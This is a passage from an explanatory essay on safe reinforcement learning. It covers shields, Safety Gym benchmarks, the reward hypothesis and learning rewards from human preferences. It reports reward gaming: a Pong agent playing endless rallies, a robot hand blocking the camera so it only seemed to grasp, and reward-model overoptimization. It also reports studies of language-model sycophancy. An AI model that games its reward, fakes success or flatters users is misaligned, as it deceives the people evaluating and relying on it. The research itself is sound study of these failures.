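so b must be 0, and the shield blocks the shortcut from then on.

A state's budget also can't be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. The software estimates this minimum by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's risk from the risks of its neighbours. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early would make the shield too permissive. The method therefore uses newer versions that also produce an upper bound.

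In tests on models with between 81 and more than 100,000 states, the shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training. They also collected more reward than agents trained with two popular methods that try to keep a measure of unsafe behavior low. However, they learned more slowly than plain PPO, especially when the direct route to the goal was dangerous. The budget may be part of the reason, because it adds states and actions that the agent has to learn about.

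### How large the model can get

Computing a shield takes little time per state, but the number of states multiplies with every moving object. On a road with 20 cells in front of the cliff, the car in the example has 21 possible distances and 5 speeds, or 105 states. Four such cars together have 105⁴ states, or about 120 million.

| Source | Environment | States in the model | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
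| Alshiekh and colleagues | Water tank | 602 | under 1 s |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding Under Partial Observability* | Maze with hidden traps | 37 | 2 s |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding Under Partial Observability* | Patrolling robots, partly visible | 5,976 | 167 s |
| Jansen and colleagues | Pac-Man | about 10¹² | about 6 h for the largest maze |

Jansen and colleagues could handle 10¹² states because they never built the whole model. They computed the risk separately for each position, looked only ten steps ahead, and ignored ghosts too far away to matter. They also analyzed each ghost separately and combined the results. The largest maze took 269,426 calculations, averaging about 0.07 seconds each. Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at billions of states and warn that real applications may require far more.

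Another way to save work is to compute risks only for situations that actually arise. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a two-player version of the game Snake. While the snake moves along a corridor, the program computes the risk of each turn at the next crossing. The computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps the program looks ahead. In the worst case, looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but looking nearly 30 steps ahead took minutes. The method therefore suits agents that have time between decisions or can safely wait, which may not be true of a car on an icy road.

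A simple Snake agent won 96 of 100 games with its shield on, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. But in a later test of a more aggressive agent over 1,000 games without a shield, the version trained without one won 870 and the version trained with one won 698, because it had never encountered the collisions that the shield prevented. Penalizing agents for blocked actions helped, but they still won no more than 776 games.

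### When the agent can't see everything

All these shields assume that the agent knows which state it is in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding Under Partial Observability* drops this assumption. Its shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given what it has seen, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. This makes even small models harder to handle. The maze in the table has only 37 states but 2³⁷ − 1 (about 137 billion) possible sets of states, most of which never occur. But the engineer needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are.

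In six environments, unshielded agents violated the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and shielded agents never did. In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one.

The researchers also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. Removing it suddenly led to 1,867 violations during the rest of training, while phasing it out gradually led to 27. This suggests the Snake agents might also have done better if their shield had been phased out, though nobody tested that.

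In one of the six environments, Evade, the shield barely helped. The agent has to reach a door while a faster robot chases it, and it can see only nearby cells unless it spends a turn scanning the whole grid. The shield rarely blocked an action, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good alternative. The blocked actions were also very unlikely to cause a collision. Finding the door was the hard part. An agent that moved at random reached it about 1 percent of the time without a shield and 8 percent with one.

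A shield can even lower the reward. In another environment, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel. When episodes were very short, the unshielded rover often reached its goal by taking the risk of running out, while the shielded one kept turning back to refuel and never arrived.

### Continuous and unknown dynamics

Real cars and drones move continuously rather than from cell to cell. The simulated car of Alshiekh and colleagues had a continuous position and heading, but their shield used only information about which walls were within 60 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, so a quarter turn took 12 steps and 36 pixels, and a warning at 60 pixels left enough room to turn.

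Few vehicles are so simple. Könighofer and colleagues note that shields are harder to compute for continuous systems. They list several methods for these systems, including some that divide the space into cells and others that calculate every position a vehicle could reach. They also note that most verification problems become undecidable when several agents act independently, so no algorithm can solve every case.

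Often the engineer doesn't know the transition probabilities either. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses recorded transitions to estimate a range for each probability. Suppose an action caused a crash in 2 of 100 recorded attempts. The best estimate of its risk is 2 percent, but at 95 percent confidence the true figure could be as high as 7 percent. If the limit is 5 percent, a shield based on the best estimate allows the action, while a robust shield blocks it. With 200 crashes in 10,000 attempts, the range narrows to about 1.7 to 2.3 percent, so the robust shield also allows the action.

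The method combines these ranges with a risk budget like the one described above. Its safety guarantee holds with the confidence the engineer chose for the ranges. The shield permits exactly the policies that are safe under the worst probabilities in the ranges. The method is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues because it guarantees safety with any amount of data, but the best reward only as the data grows. With too little data, it may be unable to certify any policy as safe.

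The method assumes that data is already available from earlier runs or a simulator. In the example above, it took 200 crashes to show that the action was acceptable. A simulator avoids real crashes, but then the guarantee depends on how closely its probabilities match the real ones.

### Software that writes the model

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame poor tools for the limited use of shields. They say the only program that computed shields for probabilistic environments was their own, Tempest. Users had to run it from a command line, write the model in a specialised language, PRISM, and connect the output to their training code by hand. Most reinforcement learning researchers work in Python and have never used PRISM.

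Their new library, TempestPy, computes a shield from within Python and attaches it to any environment that uses the Gymnasium interface. A second library, MiniGridSafe, extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and moving adversaries. It also translates each environment into a PRISM model automatically. A user can create the model, compute the shield and start training in one short script.

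They demonstrated the libraries on two grids, with five training runs per setting. On a slippery path beside lava, agents with shields set to risk limits of 1 and 0.1 percent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal but kept falling in. In the second grid, where an adversary patrols the route, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture, while the shielded one soon reached the goal reliably.

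Pranger and Könighofer developed the tool, so they have some reason to see tooling as the main obstacle, but the manual work they describe would put off anyone who only wanted to try a shield. Their libraries remove this work for grid worlds, where the rules already exist as code. For other environments, the user must still write the model and a function that converts the agent's observations into the model's variables. This function is much like a labelling function and presents the same difficulties when the observations are camera images. Tempest also still lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

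### Why learn if there is already a model?

Someone with an accurate model of an environment can in principle compute a good policy from it without learning. Researchers might therefore see little use for a method that requires both a model and a learning agent.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the need for a model is the main drawback of shields, but consider it unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the situation, something has to represent that dependence. But the model can leave out details that don't affect safety. In Pac-Man, the full model needs about 10⁵⁰ states because it records which dots are left, and each dot doubles the number. The dots don't affect how dangerous the ghosts are, so the shield's model can ignore them and needs only about 10¹² states. Nobody could compute the best policy from the full model, but a learning agent can improve its score while the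 shield protects it from the ghosts. In the water tank example, the engineer knows how water flows but not how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn that part.

This reply works well when the danger depends on a few things with known rules, such as walls, ghosts or water levels. It is less convincing for a car in a busy street, where safety depends on most of what is in view. If the abstraction includes the possibility that pedestrians step out at any moment, the shield may hardly let the car move. If it assumes that they stay on the pavement, the guarantee fails when one steps off.

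Many researchers also have little need for safety during training, because their agents learn in games and simulators, where a crash only means a restart. For them, the main attraction of a shield is faster learning. Shields often speed up learning, but they did not in Seaquest and barely did in Evade. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields were also first used mostly in games and have only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving.

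## Atari, Gym and Safety Gym: benchmarks that supply the reward

Seaquest, the submarine game in which a shield made no difference to learning, is one of several dozen Atari games that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. Every game comes with a reward, so researchers can test a new algorithm without writing down what the agent should achieve. Other popular benchmarks also supply the reward, which saves a great deal of work and fixes in advance what counts as a better result.

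### The game score as the reward

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned the games of the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, into a test for learning algorithms. The software runs each game in an emulator. The agent sees a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is typically the change in the game's score since the previous frame.

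A researcher who invents both the task and the algorithm can unintentionally shape one to suit the other. Bellemare and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the reward from commercial games, whose designers had no learning algorithm to favour. They tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, which they picked largely at random.

Scores borrowed from games can mislead an agent just as hand-written rewards can. In Bellemare and colleagues' comparison, the best policy for Tennis was a baseline that in effect did not play and so lost no points. An agent could even prolong a match forever by never serving. The researchers let users end an episode after a set number of frames but did not change the reward.

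The Atari games soon became hard to avoid, because each paper that used them gave later researchers another reason to do the same. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most reinforcement learning publications since the release had used the games as evidence, which made it "crucial" to use them again for comparison.

### One number per step

In 2016, OpenAI put Atari games, board games, simulated robots and textbook exercises behind a single programming interface, described in *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016). The learning program sends an action to the environment and gets back an observation, a reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and a debugging field called "info". *Behavior Cloning in OpenAI using Case Based Reasoning* (2020) notes that Gym's rules forbid agents to use this field to gain an advantage.

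Gym's website had a scoreboard for every environment. Brockman and colleagues wanted the scoreboards to encourage peer review, not competition, and asked users to explain their methods and link to their code. They suggested measuring the average reward per episode after training and the time an algorithm needs to learn. One simple way to measure learning time is to count the episodes until the average reward passes a threshold, so both measures depend on the reward the environment supplies.

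*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) describes the Gym interface as the de facto standard in reinforcement learning research. The newer shielding tools support its successor, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose a researcher wants a Seaquest agent to surface whenever its oxygen runs low, before the tank is empty:

G(low → (not empty U surfaced))

Gym doesn't supply these propositions, so the researcher has to write a labelling function that reads the oxygen level and the submarine's depth from the screen or the console's memory. A small program between the environment and the learning algorithm can then track the automaton and replace the game score with a reward for satisfying the formula.

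The results are harder to fit into the benchmark. Suppose this agent satisfies the formula in 98 percent of its games and scores 450 points, while an ordinary agent scores 600 but runs out of oxygen in a third of its games. A Seaquest scoreboard ranks the ordinary agent first and has no column for how often an agent satisfies the formula. Another group might use a slightly different formula, or a labelling function that detects low oxygen a second later, so its percentage would not be directly comparable.

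Brockman and colleagues gave a Gym environment a new version number after every change, because results from before and after a change aren't comparable. Replacing the reward is one such change, so the lap counts from the reward machine experiments on HalfCheetah, for example, can't show how those methods would rank on the standard HalfCheetah task.

### Safety as a second number

Formal specification might have had a better chance with safety, where a single score mixes up getting the task done and avoiding harm. In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of environments for agents that must respect safety constraints while they learn. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, starts from a premise that formal methods researchers share, that a designer should state safety requirements separately from the task.

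Ray and colleagues argue that a designer who subtracts a penalty from the reward for each collision has to guess its size, because no calculation made before training can determine which penalty corresponds to the intended level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to collide, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. They add that a rule against striking people stays valid whatever a robot is building, so it should carry over to new tasks more easily than a reward does.

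The Safety Gym paper expresses safety requirements as a constrained Markov decision process, which is an ordinary MDP with one or more cost functions, each with a limit on its expected total. The paper discusses many other ideas of safety, including human labels for dangerous states, reversible actions and human overseers, but it doesn't discuss temporal logic or cite the shielding paper that AAAI had published the year before.

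In their experiments, Ray and colleagues fold all safety requirements into one cost:

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many episodes, and c_t is 1 if the agent does something unsafe at step t and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and d is 25. The environment returns the cost in Gym's info field, so the interface stays the same.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: a simple point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach goal positions, press buttons or push a box. Unsafe events include entering a hazard zone, touching a fragile vase or a pillar, pressing the wrong button and touching a moving object. Each combination of robot and task comes in three versions, with no, some or many dangers, which makes 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The layout changes at random in every episode,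 so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. PPO and TRPO, an older, related algorithm, do not use the cost. Their Lagrangian versions subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ during training while the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to satisfy the constraint at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments relative to PPO.

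| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Rate of unsafe steps over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit but lost most of the reward. CPO exceeded the limit, contradicting an earlier result by Achiam and others. The Doggo robot learned to walk well without constraints, but its reward was close to zero with either Lagrangian method. The benchmark therefore left later researchers plenty of room to report improvements.

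### What an average allows

An agent can satisfy the constraint by spending 25 steps in hazard zones in every episode, or by spending none in 39 out of 40 episodes and all 1,000 steps of the fortieth, because both average 25 steps per episode. A shield for the rule "never enter a hazard" would prevent both, provided that its abstraction was correct and a safe action existed at the start.

The total also doesn't depend on the order of events, so a rule such as keeping a valve open for three seconds again needs extra memory in the state. Because every unsafe step adds 1, brushing against a vase counts as much as hitting a moving object.

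The limit is even looser during training. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard algorithms without a model or a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, a problem that a shield avoids.

Some of the gap comes from setting the cost limit at 25. Costs are never negative, so only a policy with no chance of an unsafe step meets a limit of 0. If each episode ended at the first unsafe event, the expected cost would equal the probability of such an event, and a limit of 0.05 would mean the same as the 5 percent risk budget in the newer shields. Constrained MDPs can therefore express some safety specifications exactly. But a Safety Gym user can start training with only the simulator's record of unsafe events,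 while a shield user also needs a model.

### The successors of Safety Gym

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Safety Gym as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Other groups built on it with Bullet Safety Gym, which used a different physics engine and added robots, and *GUARD* (2023), which extended the original code.

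Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium*, partly because the original depended on a software package that had not been updated since 2021. Their version installs with one command and adds new robots, camera-based tasks and multi-agent tasks. They also published code for 16 algorithms and tested them in 54 environments.

Ji and colleagues kept the cost limit of 25. In tasks where a simulated robot must run without going too fast, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98 percent compared with PPO but earned 45 percent less reward. Navigation was harder. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 14 of 20 tasks, and CPO did so in 8. When a racing car had to press buttons, all eight constrained algorithms exceeded the limit, and none earned more than 2 percent of PPO's reward.

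Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the rate of unsafe steps over the whole of training, the measure on which a shield would do best, but later comparisons often left it out. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) finds that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. An algorithm that crashes constantly while it learns then looks as good as one that never crashes, if their final policies are equally safe.

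Yuan and colleagues came closer to providing what a formal method needs. Their benchmark extends Gym so that a program can retrieve the environment's equations of motion and constraints in symbolic form. They did this mainly so that control theorists, who usually start from a model, could compare their controllers with learned ones.

### The reward hypothesis under test

An interface with a single reward fits the reward hypothesis, the field's founding assumption that a scalar reward can express any goal. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, traces it to a 2004 proposal by Richard Sutton. Ray and colleagues also appeal to it when they argue that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints, much as reward functions can express goals.

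The hypothesis has exceptions, so a benchmark with a single number excludes some goals. Besides their two-state example, Abel and colleagues describe a simple grid task that no Markov reward captures, in which the agent may choose any direction but must always move that way. Four policies do this, and no Markov reward ranks exactly those four above all others. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters little to a benchmark designer, who knows the environment, but more to someone who wants to state a task once and reuse it, as a temporal logic formula allows.

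In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or gambles over histories, and prove that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theory of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

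| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same chance of a third doesn't change the preference. |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
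| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor. |

Under these conditions, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

The task "A, then B" breaks the fifth condition. A history that goes to B and one that avoids it have equal value, because neither completes the task by itself. If a visit to A comes first, the history that goes to B is better. But under the formula, the difference between them is then γ(t) times their original difference, so it must still be zero. The condition holds again if the designer's observations record whether the robot has been to A, which is the memory that an automaton provides. Bowling and colleagues similarly answer Abel and colleagues' two-state example by saying that it breaks the fifth condition and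 that extra state can repair it.

A researcher who uses a standard benchmark can't make this repair and still be using the benchmark, because adding state and a new reward creates a new environment. The expressiveness results are therefore a bigger problem for benchmark researchers than for engineers, who can add whatever the task needs.

Constrained MDPs, the form that Safety Gym standardised, also fall outside the hypothesis. With a cost limit of 25, consider three invented plans:

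| Plan | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 20 | yes |
| Reckless | 20 | 40 | no |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Coin toss between careful and idle | 5 | 10 | yes |
| Coin toss between reckless and idle | 10 | 20 | yes |

The designer prefers the careful plan to the reckless one, because the reckless one breaks the limit. If a coin toss replaces either plan with idleness half the time, both options are within the limit, and the designer prefers the reckless one for its higher reward. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example of this kind and another that violates continuity. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* likewise places constrained MDPs among the problems that no fixed reward over states and actions can express. Lagrangian methods get around this by changing the penalty during training.

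Safety Gym departed from the single reward, and researchers still adopted it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, observes that the problems people want to solve are more often than not easiest to specify with several objectives. Using several reward signals also adds expressive power in theory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can together characterise any set of deterministic policies, including the set of four policies that each always move in a single direction.

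In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of task that scalar Markov rewards typically can't express: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do. For example, a modal task might require that the agent always be able to return to its starting point. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can't express this requirement either, because LTL formulas describe traces, and a trace records only what the agent did. A benchmark based on LTL formulas would therefore also have been unable to include some tasks.

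### Doubts about the scores

Comparisons on these benchmarks are also less reliable than they look. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 144 reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, excluding purely theoretical ones. Of these, 131 included benchmark experiments, but only 51 included an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works.

They then measured how many training runs a fair ranking needs. They ran eight standard algorithms in 14 classic environments, with about 334,000 runs for each pair of algorithm and environment, and treated the results as the truth. They drew small samples from these runs and checked whether the usual statistical methods gave the right answer. They advise against relying on those methods with fewer than 100 runs per pair, and some rankings needed 1,000 or more. Highly cited papers often use one, three or five runs. Safety Gym's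 baselines used three runs per environment, so using 100 would have taken about 33 times as much computing.

Researchers also don't always measure the same thing on the same benchmark. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, show that within a few years researchers were using many different evaluation methods for the Atari games. Jordan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that weighting every Atari game equally had led to misleading claims of superhuman performance. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), which examines a popular environment with a hopping robot, calls for more work on what such benchmarks represent.

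Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment, but rely on smaller experiments to understand it. Their example is a grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 for a near goal and 10 for a far one. By measuring how good each policy was in every cell, including cells the agent seldom visits, they found that starting the agent in varied places improves its behaviour everywhere. Formal methods also work best in small environments, when the probabilities are known. If reviewers gave small experiments more weight, the grid worlds in papers on shields and reward machines might count for more.

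### The common test that formal methods lacked

Shared scores still made it easier to compare results. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) describes how missing data, changing software and small differences in code make earlier results hard to reproduce, and argues that consistent metrics and benchmarks would speed up progress. Ray and colleagues similarly complained that, before Safety Gym, every paper on safe exploration used its own environments and scoring methods.

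Much the same is true of formal methods. Researchers working on reward machines reused the office grid and the water world, those training agents on temporal logic formulas reused grids of letters and coloured zones, and those working on shields used Pac-Man, water tanks and small mazes. None of these environments became a hard, shared benchmark for all three methods, with fixed formulas, a fixed labelling function and an agreed measure. In most cases, the researchers who proposed a method also chose the formulas, the kind of bias Bellemare and colleagues wanted to avoid by using commercial games.

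Gym's interface allowed for formal reward specification. Safety Gym returns costs through the info field, and a formal methods group could have returned propositions the same way. MiniGridSafe, which supplies a model with each grid, shows that a benchmark package of this kind is feasible, but it appeared only in 2026 and contains only grid worlds.

Benchmark design therefore better explains why formal specifications were neglected in safety research than why they were neglected for objectives in general. Researchers on safe exploration had no standard benchmark in 2019, and the one they adopted, Safety Gym, required little change to their methods. Its safety signal, called a cost, is just one more number, so existing algorithms could compete once someone added an adjustable penalty. A benchmark built on formulas would have required every competitor to handle an automaton as well, and it might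 have attracted fewer entries even with OpenAI's backing.

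## Rewards learned from human preferences

Benchmarks come with a reward, but for a new task someone has to supply one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning it from people's judgements. One example in the paper is a robot that cleans a table. It isn't clear how to calculate a reward from the robot's sensors, but almost anyone can tell a clean table from a dirty one. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), says the aim is to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions", whereas formal methods researchers wanted people to write goals more exactly. Dario Amodei, who had described the CoastRunners boat the year before, co-wrote both the paper and the post.

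### From clips to a reward

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to maximise the rewards predicted by a neural network, the reward model. In the second, software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The third adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

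The fitting uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons that resembles the rating system in chess. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Suppose a simulated robot begins to flip in clip 1 and hops on the spot in clip 2, and the reward model predicts totals of 2 and 1. The formula gives a probability of 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent, that a person picks clip 1. Training reduces the loss −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the reward model more. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the probability for clip 1 to 71 percent.

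The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same probability as any other pair that differs by 1. No particular score therefore means that the robot has done a backflip, whereas a temporal logic formula is either satisfied or not.

The learned reward also has the same memory problem as a hand-written one. In the robot tasks it depends only on the current observation and action, and in the Atari games on the last four frames, so it can't express "A, then B" over a longer period. Christiano and colleagues mention that the reward could instead come from a network that reads the whole history.

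### The experiments of 2017

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" took eight simulated robot tasks from Gym and seven Atari games, hid the reward from the agent, and used it afterwards to score the result. The method could therefore be compared with others on existing benchmarks, which is hard to do with a method that replaces the reward with a formula.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Each Atari game took 5,500 comparisons, and results varied. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat the same algorithm trained on the game score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

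A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant. The researchers gave the feedback and judged the elegance themselves, so this is a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison.

People had to keep comparing the agent's behavior throughout training. When they gave comparisons only at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Feedback throughout training could also fail. A robot hand meant to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

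Collecting human preferences was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

### Language models

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset yielded at least about 200,000 comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and used it to train the language model with PPO, adding a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

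The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons between models of the same size. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But they agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the data did not define a single exact objective.

This use of reinforcement learning also removes a main reason for using automata, which is to keep track of earlier events. Each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. The reward model takes the whole text as input, so it needs no separate memory.

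Preference training is still standard in 2026, after a model has learned to predict text and imitate curated answers. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. For reasoning models and agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes rewards from automatic checks as the dominant approach. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses both these rewards and rewards learned from preferences. Its developers downloaded an existing reward model for the preference stage, so they collected no new human judgements for it.

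### What each method costs

To specify a backflip in temporal logic, an engineer would define propositions such as "off the ground", "upside down" and "upright", set a threshold for each, and write a formula that requires them in the right order. In a simulator that reports height and joint angles, this might take no longer than the two hours OpenAI spent on its reward. But the formula would accept a clumsy flip, and also a forward one unless the engineer ruled it out. People who compared clips could favour graceful backward flips without defining "graceful" or "backward". They also didn't need a model of the simulator, whereas a shield would require one.

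About 57 percent of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's early language models asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and nobody has a labelling function for "a good story". In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the basic reason for using preference data is that nobody can write down precisely what people want from a model's answers.

A formula takes less work to apply than human preferences, since software can check any number of runs against it. Preference data also goes out of date. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, note that a new safety policy may require new labels, and that labellers given vague instructions rely on their own assumptions. In one of their experiments, some labellers favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users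 in other countries.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

A reward model is also not guaranteed to match what people want, and an agent that maximises its score can behave worse as a result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. As they then optimised a language model against a small reward model, the score that the large model gave its answers first rose and then fell.

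One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one the small model scores highest. The large model's average score for the chosen answers then follows

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

where α and β depend on the small reward model, and d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual answers. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000, it has fallen to 0.75. Reinforcement learning produces a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

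Larger reward models and more data helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original version had much the same effect as stopping training early. Dropping the reward model doesn't solve overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

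A hand-written formula has no fitted errors of this kind, but a learned labelling function does, so an agent can game it too.

### Flattery

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-known fault that researchers attribute to preference training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several new replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

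Preference training may still not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models before and after preference training. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores in percent.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
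| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Scores rose in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and most of the sycophancy was there beforehand. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' result. If a reward model favours agreement on a third of questions and correction on the others, training on it can move the overall rate of sycophancy either way. The reward model does have a fault, but removing it would leave most of the sycophancy in these three models.

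### Did preferences displace formal specifications?

Preference learning solved a problem that formal specifications were also meant to solve, and it spread much further, but there is little sign that its inventors compared the two. Christiano and colleagues review earlier work on ratings, rankings and demonstrations but cite nothing on temporal logic or automata, although Fu and Topcu, and Sadigh and colleagues, had published their learning methods three years earlier. The alternatives they discuss are hand-written rewards and demonstrations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a later research agenda, does cite a paper on verifying neural networks, but such verification checks a finished network rather than giving it a goal. These omissions can't show whether the researchers rejected formal languages or never thought of them.

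Learning from preferences became standard for language models, where there were no ready propositions to build a formal specification from. In robotics, where propositions are easier to define, Manganaris and colleagues still listed reward functions and demonstrations as the conventional methods in 2026. Formal specification would probably have stayed marginal there even if nobody had invented preference learning. It is more plausible that preference learning drew away researchers who cared about safety, since the 2017 paper came from the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind. Testing that would require evidence about what those researchers would otherwise have worked on.

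### Systems that combine the two

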